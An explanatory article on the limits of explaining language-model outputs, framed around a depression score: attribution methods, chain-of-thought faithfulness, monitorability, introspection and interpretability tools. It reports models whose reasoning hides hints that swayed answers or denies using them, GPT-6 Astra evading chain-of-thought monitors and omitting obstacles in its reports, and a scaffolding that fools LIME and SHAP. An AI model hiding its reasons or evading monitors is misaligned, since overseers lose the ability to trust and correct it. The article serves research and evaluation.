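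The attribution also doesn't show why the words affected the score. "I don't see the point" might have raised it because the model connected the phrase with hopelessness. Or the model might have reacted to the negative wording, even if the patient was talking about staff meetings. Barez and colleagues also distinguish between showing which inputs matter and showing how the model uses them. Asking the model for its reasons may not settle the question, because the reasons it gives can leave out things that affected the answer, as *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found with medical questions.

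### Can attention weights serve as an explanation?

The model already computes how much weight to give each earlier token, so reading these attention weights seems to provide the same information with less computation. A high weight on "sleep" might seem to show that the model based its answer on that word.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this idea on a range of language tasks. The attention weights often did not correlate with importance scores based on gradients, and very different weights could lead to the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that Jain and Wallace found these alternative weights by shuffling the originals and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave a similar output.

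Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They found that a simpler network performed better when given the learned weights, but did poorly with the artificial alternatives. So the learned weights contained useful information about the words, even if other weights could produce the same answers. But they also found that on some datasets a model with equal weights for every word did about as well, so attention can't have been essential there.

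*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises a study in which Serrano and Smith removed words from the input. The words with the highest weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but the researchers often had to remove many words before the model changed its decision.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned older text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A current language model has many such mechanisms in each of its dozens of layers, so there is no single set of weights to read. In the later layers, the list of numbers for "sleep" also contains information from other words in the interview, so a high weight on "sleep" may be due to something the patient said three sentences earlier. For a psychologist, attention weights are therefore a weaker guide to what affected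 the score than deleting the phrase and running the model again.

### Different methods, different words

In the two-phrase case, every method ranks "I don't see the point" first. However, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared widely used methods and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no established way to decide between them.

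*DMDIntel* (2026) compared several methods on two small language models, using a negative sentence and a hateful one. SHAP and integrated gradients produced short lists of important words, while two other methods produced longer ones. The study's own method came closest to reference lists of the words that should matter. This comparison depends on the quality of the reference lists, because a model may have used words that no sensible reader would choose.

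Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, since one may measure the effect of removing a phrase and the other the effect of changing a number slightly. Barez and colleagues mention more worrying results, in which some attribution methods proved insensitive to the model's parameters. A method that gives much the same explanation for a trained model and for one with scrambled parameters can't be describing what the trained model learned.

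### How to fool LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately hide what a model uses. They built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender, using datasets about criminal defendants, crime in different communities and loan applicants. They then added two components:

- a detector that distinguishes real records from the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create
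- a harmless classifier that makes its decisions from unrelated information.

The system sent real people's records to the biased classifier and the artificial copies to the harmless one. Its decisions about real people therefore remained discriminatory, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP were based mostly on the harmless classifier's outputs. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of both methods did not identify race or gender as important.

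The experiment used tables of data and the deception was intentional, so it doesn't show that vendors of assessment software do this. The weakness it exposed can matter even without deceit. LIME and SHAP estimate a phrase's influence from how the model's output changes when the input is altered, and a transcript with missing phrases can look odd. If the interviewer asks "How are you sleeping?" and the next line is blank, the model may count the silence as a sign of depression. LIME or SHAP would then underestimate the influence of the missing answer, because deleting it removed one sign of depression but added another.

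### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model will respond to a change. Their main theorem applies under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.
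- The method is also linear. If a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input must get the attribution that it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave in one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
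- The input can vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof could extend to inputs with separate values if there are more than a few.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a small change in one input would raise or lower the output. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the answer from the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing without further knowledge about the model or the data.

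The theorem does not apply directly to a phrase that is only present or absent, because such a phrase has too few values. But two phrases are enough to illustrate the difficulty if we compare the original model with an invented second one.

| Phrases left in | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| "I barely sleep" only | 8 | 11 |
| "I don't see the point" only | 13 | 16 |
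| Both | 16 | 16 |

Both models have Shapley values of 3.5 and 8.5, but deleting "I barely sleep" from the full transcript lowers the first model's score by three points and leaves the second model's unchanged. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not predict the effect of the deletion.

The theorem is about guarantees that cover every model in the class, so a method might still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

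Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The narrower reading is more useful to a psychologist because it leaves her another way to investigate the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. This can take many runs, roughly 20,000 in one of their examples, which checks whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. But if the psychologist only wants to know whether the score depends on the sleep phrase, she can already answer that better from the table of four scores than from the 3.5.

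### Attribution in research on depression and suicide risk

These limits matter because mental-health researchers rely heavily on the methods. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, which covers depression detection, 70% of the studies mainly used SHAP to explain their models and 15% used LIME. The review attributes SHAP's popularity partly to the appeal of its mathematical guarantees in clinical work, where explanations must be "reliable and defensible". But the guarantees apply only to how SHAP divides a score, and a clinician must also defend the score itself.

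*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* applied SHAP to a language model that classified conversations from a crisis text line for young people. Words about the self, negation, low self-esteem and isolation tended to push the model towards predicting suicidal thoughts. The researchers could not publish real conversations for privacy reasons, so they illustrated the attributions with an invented one. They cautioned that a word has no fixed effect in this kind of model, so a list of "suicidal words" from one set of conversations may not apply to another.

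In that study, attribution showed that the model gave little importance to "sschluss gemacht", a misspelling of the German for "broke up". A clinician might well consider a break-up important. She could correct the spelling and run the model again to find out whether the misspelling was the reason.

Some explanations highlight words that the method did not score directly. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* used clinical notes about American veterans. A language model turned each word into a list of numbers, the researchers averaged these lists across each note, and a second model predicted the risk from the average. SHAP identified the most influential numbers in that average, and a further step compared them with each word's numbers to choose which words to highlight. The highlighted words could therefore be wrong if either step is inaccurate.

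*Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* used a final system that combined several neural networks, but the researchers ran SHAP and LIME on other, simpler models. They therefore did not present the results as explanations of the final system's decisions.

Studies also differ in what they mean by a good explanation. In *R-GCRED*, people rated explanations of depression predictions for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. LIME averaged 3.42, SHAP 3.68 and the study's own system 4.46. These ratings show which explanations people preferred, but they don't measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what produced the output.

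Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, avoided some of these problems by prompting a language model to extract readable factors linked to depression from 186 clinical interviews. An ordinary linear regression then used these factors to predict each person's score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its last question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. On the test set, the predictions were off by 2.91 points on average, which could move many patients into a different severity band. A psychologist can see how much each factor added to a score without using SHAP or LIME, but would still have to check the factors against the interview, because the language model that extracted them is still opaque.

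### When the output is a whole report

All these calculations need a number to divide up, and a written report isn't a number. Naudot and colleagues' model answered in words, so they used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. They then measured how closely the answer to a shortened input matched the answer to the full one. If deleting a symptom changed the answer a lot, that symptom received a high attribution.

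This measure could miss the most important changes in a long report. Changing "denies suicidal thoughts" to "reports suicidal thoughts" alters one word and might hardly affect the similarity, while harmlessly reordering the paragraphs might affect it more. The measure also shows only that the report changed, so the psychologist would have to compare the versions herself to find out how.

Another option is to calculate attributions for each output token separately, as *TokenShapley* (2025) does for answers based on supplied text. For a report of 1,000 tokens and an interview of 300 sentences, this would produce 300,000 attributions, many of them for words like "the".

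The model's input also includes the report it has written so far. Once it has written "moderately severe depression", a treatment recommendation may follow mainly from those words. If the software deletes sentences from the interview but keeps the earlier part of the report fixed, the interview may seem to have little influence on the recommendation. If it has the model rewrite the whole report instead, the recommendation may disappear or turn into a different one, and the software needs a rule for deciding whether the original and new results are comparable.

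The task is more manageable if the psychologist tests one statement in the report at a time. Suppose the report mentions a risk of suicide. She could run the model 20 times with "I don't see the point" in the transcript and 20 times without it, and count how many reports mention the risk. If 18 do when the phrase is included and 3 do when it is removed, that part of the report depends on the phrase. She can then check the recording to find out what the patient was talking about.

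## Can a model explain its own answer?

A psychologist who receives a score of 16 will probably ask the model "Why did you give this patient 16?" before she tries deleting phrases from the transcript. The model may reply that the patient barely sleeps and sees no point in things. This explanation may be right, but the model generates it one predicted token at a time, like all its text, and that process doesn't require the reasons to match the calculation that led to the 16. The raters who helped to train the model could judge whether an explanation was clear and plausible, but they couldn't see whether it was true.

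### Reasons written before and after the score

When the psychologist asks the model why it gave a score of 16, its reply is a post-hoc explanation. The model wrote the reasons after it had given the score, so the reasons can't have influenced the score. She can test this kind of explanation by opening a new conversation, pasting in the same transcript with an invented score of 9, and asking the model why it chose 9. If it justifies the 9 as fluently as it justified the 16, she can learn little from its explanations about how it reaches a score.

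A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users can ask for one, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write one by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this training as reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned a reward. The reasoning text becomes part of the model's input, as the earlier part of a report does, so a line such as "sleep problems: 3" can affect the total.

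A model can also give an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning it has written. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers examined activations and found models that settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. Such reasoning appears before the score, but it explains the score no better than a reply to "why?" afterward would.

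### The hint test

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with its stated ones. Researchers get around this by adding a reason themselves and checking whether the model's explanation includes it. Applied to the depression score, the test would go like this:

1. Run the model on the transcript alone. The score is 16.
2. Add a cue that should not decide the matter, such as "The referring doctor thinks this is severe depression", and run the model again.
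3. If the score stays at 16, discard the case, because the cue had no visible influence to report.
4. If the score rises to, say, 21, which is in the severe band, read the explanation. It passes if it mentions the doctor's opinion and fails if it cites only what the patient said.

With the random draw switched off, the two runs differ only in the added sentence. The researcher therefore knows one thing that affected the score, though the rest of the calculation remains unknown.

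Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought justified those answers without mentioning the cues.

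### How often reasoning models mention the hint

The models in that experiment are old and had no training in reasoning at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a psychologist shouldn't assume that a long, careful explanation is complete. Some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

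Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public parameters. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, or about 29%. In those runs, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

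Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged an answer suggested by the user in 53.9% of the cases it influenced. Of the six kinds, this is the closest to the referring doctor's opinion, and at that rate the psychologist would have little better than an even chance of learning that the opinion had raised the score. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same happened with transcripts, the explanation could be less likely to mention the doctor's opinion when it was correct than when it was wrong.

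All these percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from the user, kappa, a measure of agreement between methods, fell as low as 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of the rise from 25% in 2025 to nearly 90% for the best model in 2026 may therefore reflect differences in scoring rather than in the models.

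A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out, and the search can also pick up hints that the model mentioned and then set aside. Either way, a psychologist who sees only the final answer would miss many of the acknowledgements.

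### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test is too strict. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so one that omits the hint may still describe other steps that mattered.

They first repeated the standard test on three small models. The hints included the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and black squares that marked the suggested option. At least 80% of the explanations failed. They then gave the failed explanations two more tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the text, and the explanation passed. Up to about 60% of the failed explanations passed, depending on the model, task and hint. In the other test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step. For one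 of the models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

They also asked whether the hint would turn up if the model explained itself repeatedly. Suppose that n runs gave the hinted answer and c of those runs mentioned the hint. The chance that a reader who looks at k of them finds at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 2 of 20 runs mention the doctor's opinion, someone who reads one explanation has a 10% chance of learning about it, and someone who reads ten has a 76% chance.

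With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% after 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the black squares, or a suggested answer hidden in formatting code, extra attempts made little difference. The transcriber's pause marks are more like the black squares than the professor hint. If they raised the depression score, asking the model for more explanations would probably not reveal this.

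Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can also affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, the doctor's opinion might lead the model to describe the patient's tiredness as "marked hopelessness", which might then raise the score. The psychologist would be reading a real step in the process without knowing what had prompted it.

An omission doesn't prove that the rest of an explanation is false. This helps researchers more than it helps the psychologist. Suppose the explanation correctly lists poor sleep and hopelessness but leaves out the doctor's opinion. The psychologist might then treat the score as independent confirmation of that opinion, even though the model partly based the score on it.

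### When a task can't be done without written reasoning

A chain of thought should be most informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can compute before it writes the next one. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so a person who reads those results sees part of that calculation.

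Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from universities, institutes and several rival laboratories called the chance to read a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and answers. The company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* compared leading models and rated most of them "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", with longer chains of thought generally more useful. In March 2026, OpenAI added that its models struggled to control their reasoning text, even when told it was being monitored.

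OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model's monitorability "has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In a test reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, researchers told models to change their reasoning text in particular ways. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitoring in some tests and more often omitted known obstacles when it reported on its work.

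These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Inc. Russia describes another OpenAI study, which found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the steps. According to the study, this is partly due to design choices and the cost of generating long texts.

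A psychologist has no particular reason to fear that a model will try to deceive her about a depression score. But estimating the score seems to need little written reasoning, since a model can read a transcript and print "16" straight away. If it can reach the number without a chain of thought, she can't rely on the argument from necessity to conclude that any chain of thought it does write describes how it reached the number.

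### Planting a concept and asking about it

The hint test changes the model's input. In experiments on introspection, researchers change its activations directly and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
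- The model didn't work the state out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state as a state before it reports it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, "love" might be no more than the effect of the push.

To plant the concept "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that stands for dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he changed the activations a in one layer to

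a′ = a + 2v

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models that Lindsey tested reported an injected thought, so their false-alarm rates are unlikely to exceed about 3%.

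At these rates, a "yes" is informative, but a "no" barely changes the probability that a concept was planted. Suppose researchers plant a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of those concepts and never raises a false alarm. A "no" then lowers the probability only from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

Even the successes contained claims that nobody could check. With "constellations" planted, the model named the concept correctly but also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly, details that Lindsey warns may be invented. In another trial, with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

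The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. A psychologist who asks a model "Why 16?" gives it no more help than Lindsey's shorter question did.

One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to her situation because he asked the model about something already written. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had intended it. The model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before that reply, the model said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. This shows that a model's answer about its earlier output can depend on its earlier activations, as a truthful explanation would have to, but also that the model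 can claim it intended a word it never chose.

Other researchers have repeated the detection result in models with public parameters, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that reports depended on the planted state. Researchers disagree about what the result means. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews two alternative explanations. The planted concept may cause the right report by a route that doesn't involve the model registering its own state, or it may make the preceding text look improbable, so that the model reports an oddity in the text.

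*Latent Introspection* (2026) tried to rule out a third possibility, that planting a concept just makes the model more likely to write related words. The researchers planted a concept during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model to identify it by its number in a freshly shuffled list. A tendency to write related words would not have helped the model pick the right number. Planted concepts raised correct reports by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 points for random noise of the same strength.

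Training can improve the skill. In an experiment by Rivera and Africa, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model given a small amount of extra training detected up to 95.5% of planted concepts that had not been part of that training and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a failure with a state more relevant to psychologists. Researchers planted a "pain" state that changed the model's behaviour and that they could still detect in its activations as it formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

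All these experiments test whether a model can report a single strong state that researchers chose. To explain the 16, it would have to report how a large number of weaker states combined to produce it. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe even the methods they use for calculations.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave mistaken accounts of why they had done something. In one, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned the position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

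When Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical stockings, position affected the choice, but shoppers did not give it as a reason. This is close to testing whether a language model's explanation mentions a hint that influenced its answer. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, which is why outside observers tend to suggest the same reasons. A language model could easily do something similar, because it learned what explanations sound like from text that people wrote, including their mistaken explanations of their own behaviour.

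Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the processes behind their judgements, but they accepted that people know a good deal about what they are feeling, attending to or planning. Questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 rely on this knowledge. A patient can report that she feels hopeless even if she is wrong about the cause. But the evidence that language models can report even their current states is limited to results like Lindsey's 20%, so a model's account of what it "noticed" in an interview doesn't deserve the trust that clinicians give to a patient's account of her mood.

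Models also differ from people in memory. A shopper who explains her choice the next day may remember making it, but a model that is given yesterday's score in a new conversation has no record of the earlier calculation beyond the text someone pastes in. It may produce similar activations when it processes the transcript again, but a different question or an updated version of the model can change them.

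The model is easier to study than the shopper in one respect, because a psychologist can give it the same interview many times, with one detail changed, and no run will affect the next. The shopper can't choose between the stockings again as though she had never seen them, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people.

### Changing the client's sex

Zaman and Srivastava mention a family of tests called counterfactual edits, in which researchers insert words that change a model's answer and check whether its explanation reflects those words. A psychologist can adapt this without access to the model's parameters. She copies the interview transcript and changes the patient from a woman to a man, altering only names, pronouns and phrases such as "as a mother". If the interview depends on a detail she can't swap, such as a pregnancy, she chooses something other than sex to change.

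To allow for the random draw, she then runs each version 20 times in separate conversations, asking for a score and the main reasons for it. Suppose she gets these results:

| Patient in the transcript | Average score | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 16.1 | Poor sleep, hopelessness |
| Man | 13.7 | Poor sleep, hopelessness |

If the scores within each version have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2/20), or about 0.4. The 2.4-point gap is six times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap also puts the patient in a milder severity band. The stated reasons are the same in both versions and never mention sex. They therefore leave out something that changed the score, and the psychologist shouldn't use them to justify it.

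The reasons may also change while the score stays the same. If the model attributes a woman's score of 16 to her emotional state and a man's score of 16 to pressure at work, its explanations depend on the patient's sex. Copying these explanations into a report would carry that difference into the patient's file.

If neither the score nor the reasons change, the patient's sex made no noticeable difference for this transcript. To find out how the model treats women and men in general, she would need scores for many patients. But she can repeat the test on this transcript by changing the pause marks or the referring doctor's opinion instead.

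## Which concepts can researchers find inside a model?

Changing the patient's sex in the transcript shows whether that detail affects the score, but not what happens inside the model. A psychologist might want to know whether the model represents this patient as having lost hope, and whether the score of 16 depends on it. To look for concepts in a model's activations, researchers can train a small classifier to detect a concept they have chosen, use a second network to break the activations into parts that they then try to name, or translate the activations into words.

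### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for hopelessness, a researcher could collect 1,000 interview transcripts that clinicians have marked as showing hopelessness or not. She runs the model on each transcript and saves a, the list of activations at the last token in one layer. She then fits a weight for each activation, w, and a constant, b, in the formula

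p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Fitting brings p close to 1 for the transcripts marked as hopeless and close to 0 for the others. This is ordinary logistic regression, with activations as the predictors, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

Researchers have to test the probe on new transcripts. With 4,096 activations, it can generally fit any yes-or-no labels for up to 4,097 transcripts, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect result on the 1,000 training transcripts would not show that it can classify new ones.

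A probe can score well on new text by memorising words that also appeared in its training text. Suppose a probe labels each word in an interview as describing a symptom or not. To check for memorisation, the researcher can use a control task, in which she gives each distinct word one of the two labels at random. "Tuesday" might always count as a symptom and "tired" never. Because these labels are arbitrary, the probe can only memorise them. If it scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the control task, memorisation may explain most of its success. If the control score is only 60%, the activations probably do make symptoms easy to identify.

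Neither check shows that the model uses the information. A patient's file may include her shoe size without the clinician ever considering it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, warns that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes.

Erasure experiments address this by removing what the probe found and letting the model continue. The simplest version subtracts the part of a that lies along w:

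a′ = a − [(w·a) / (w·w)] w

After this change w·a′ is zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every transcript. The researcher then compares the scores, as in this invented example:

| Change to the activations | Average estimated score |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0 |
| Remove the hopelessness direction | 13.1 |
| Make an equally large change in a random direction | 15.9 |

The random change serves as a control, because any interference might have lowered the score. It had almost no effect, so the model probably uses something along the hopelessness direction. This could still be low mood or slow speech, if the hopeless patients in the training set often had those too. If removing the direction had left the score at 16, the model might have held the same information in a second place that the probe missed.

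### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned a kind of addition using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this strategy only afterwards, so nobody would have built a probe for it.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns a large set of feature directions from a great many activations. According to Barez and colleagues, the standard number of features in a model's middle layers is four to eight times the length of the activation list, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000 for a list of 4,096. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations x as

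x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + e

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is how strongly that feature is present, and e is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. The z values are never negative, and for any one input most of them should be zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖e‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The term ‖e‖² is the sum of the squared errors. The other term adds a penalty for every feature in use, weighted by λ, which the researcher sets. Raising λ reduces the number of features in use but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making every z smaller and every d longer.

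The penalty distorts the results. Suppose an activation list contains only the direction for poor sleep, at a strength of 3. The loss is (3 − z)² + λz, where z is the value the autoencoder gives the feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. The loss is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1, z is 2.5. A faint sign of guilt at a strength of 0.4, which might matter a great deal to a clinician, would get a value of zero and end up entirely in the error. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150, but they still discard everything below the cut-off.

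The sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong features. In the toy network whose five topics formed a pentagon, sleep and guilt together produced exactly the same point as football at a strength of 0.62. An autoencoder that had learned all five directions correctly would still represent that point as football, because both descriptions reconstruct it without error and the penalty is only 0.62λ for football, compared with 2λ for the true pair. Exact coincidences should be rarer in a model with thousands of dimensions, but Barez and colleagues caution that several sets of features may reconstruct the same activations equally well. They advise researchers to present their features as one workable description rather than the true one.

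### Naming a feature and turning it up

An autoencoder's features have no names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or another language model looks for what they have in common. The label is then a hypothesis, which researchers can test by steering, that is, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

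x′ = x + αd

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up far above its normal range, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and even claimed to be the bridge. This was strong evidence that the feature was related to the bridge, but it did not show how much the feature contributes to an answer at its usual strength. A psychologist would need to know this about a feature for hopelessness.

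Barez and colleagues propose three tests for a feature, which in the depression example would work like this:

- Necessity: if a researcher removes the hopelessness feature, does hopelessness disappear from the model's account of the patient?
- Sufficiency: if she turns on only this feature for a neutral interview, does the model describe the patient as hopeless?
- Specificity: does the change affect hopelessness and leave, say, the description of the patient's sleep alone?

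### Features that split, vanish or fail to return

Some features never activate. Barez and colleagues report that these "dead" features can make up 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder. Other features change with the autoencoder's size. A small autoencoder may have one feature for the word "bank", which a larger one may usefully split into "investment bank" and "river bank", or unhelpfully split into several features that respond to the word in any context.

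Absorption is a more serious problem for assessment. In one example, a feature for words starting with S stays inactive for the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter. Training favors this because the loss is lower when one feature is active instead of two. A general hopelessness feature might similarly stay inactive when a patient says "I don't see the point", because a narrower feature already covers that phrase. A psychologist who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the remark.

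Which features researchers find also depends on chance. The training that finds them starts from random numbers, and when researchers repeat it on the same model and data with different starting numbers, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Common features with a clear meaning are usually stable, while rare ones vary a lot. Waking too early is a recognised symptom of depression but probably an uncommon subject in a model's training text, so one laboratory might find a feature for it and another might not, even in the same model. Failing to find the feature would therefore not be evidence that the model doesn't represent early waking.

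In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features did, and the team reduced its work on autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap later got a matching result when they used neurons to detect harmful text.

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that they were the wrong tool for this task. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods when the researcher already knows which concept she wants, and autoencoders for finding out what is there. On this view, a psychologist should use a probe to look for hopelessness, while an autoencoder might reveal a feature she had not thought to look for, such as one for the transcriber's pause marks. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still considers autoencoders "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed". He wrote this in Dehaene, Naccache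 and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited on a newer method. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, researchers may have less need for a second network to interpret them.

### The Jacobian lens

The newer method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the words that a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text. Its output is already in words, so nobody has to label anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models.

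A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Let h be the list of numbers for one token in a middle layer, and h′ the list for that token or a later one after the last layer. If a tiny increase in the fifth number of h raises the ninth number of h′ half as much, the corresponding entry in the table is 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for a thousand texts and averaged them:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

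They then applied the model's own final step to Jh:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the list, and W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout. A pattern may favour a word in a single text for reasons specific to that text, so averaging across texts is meant to leave only the pattern's general tendency. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It works well near the end of the model and less well in earlier layers.

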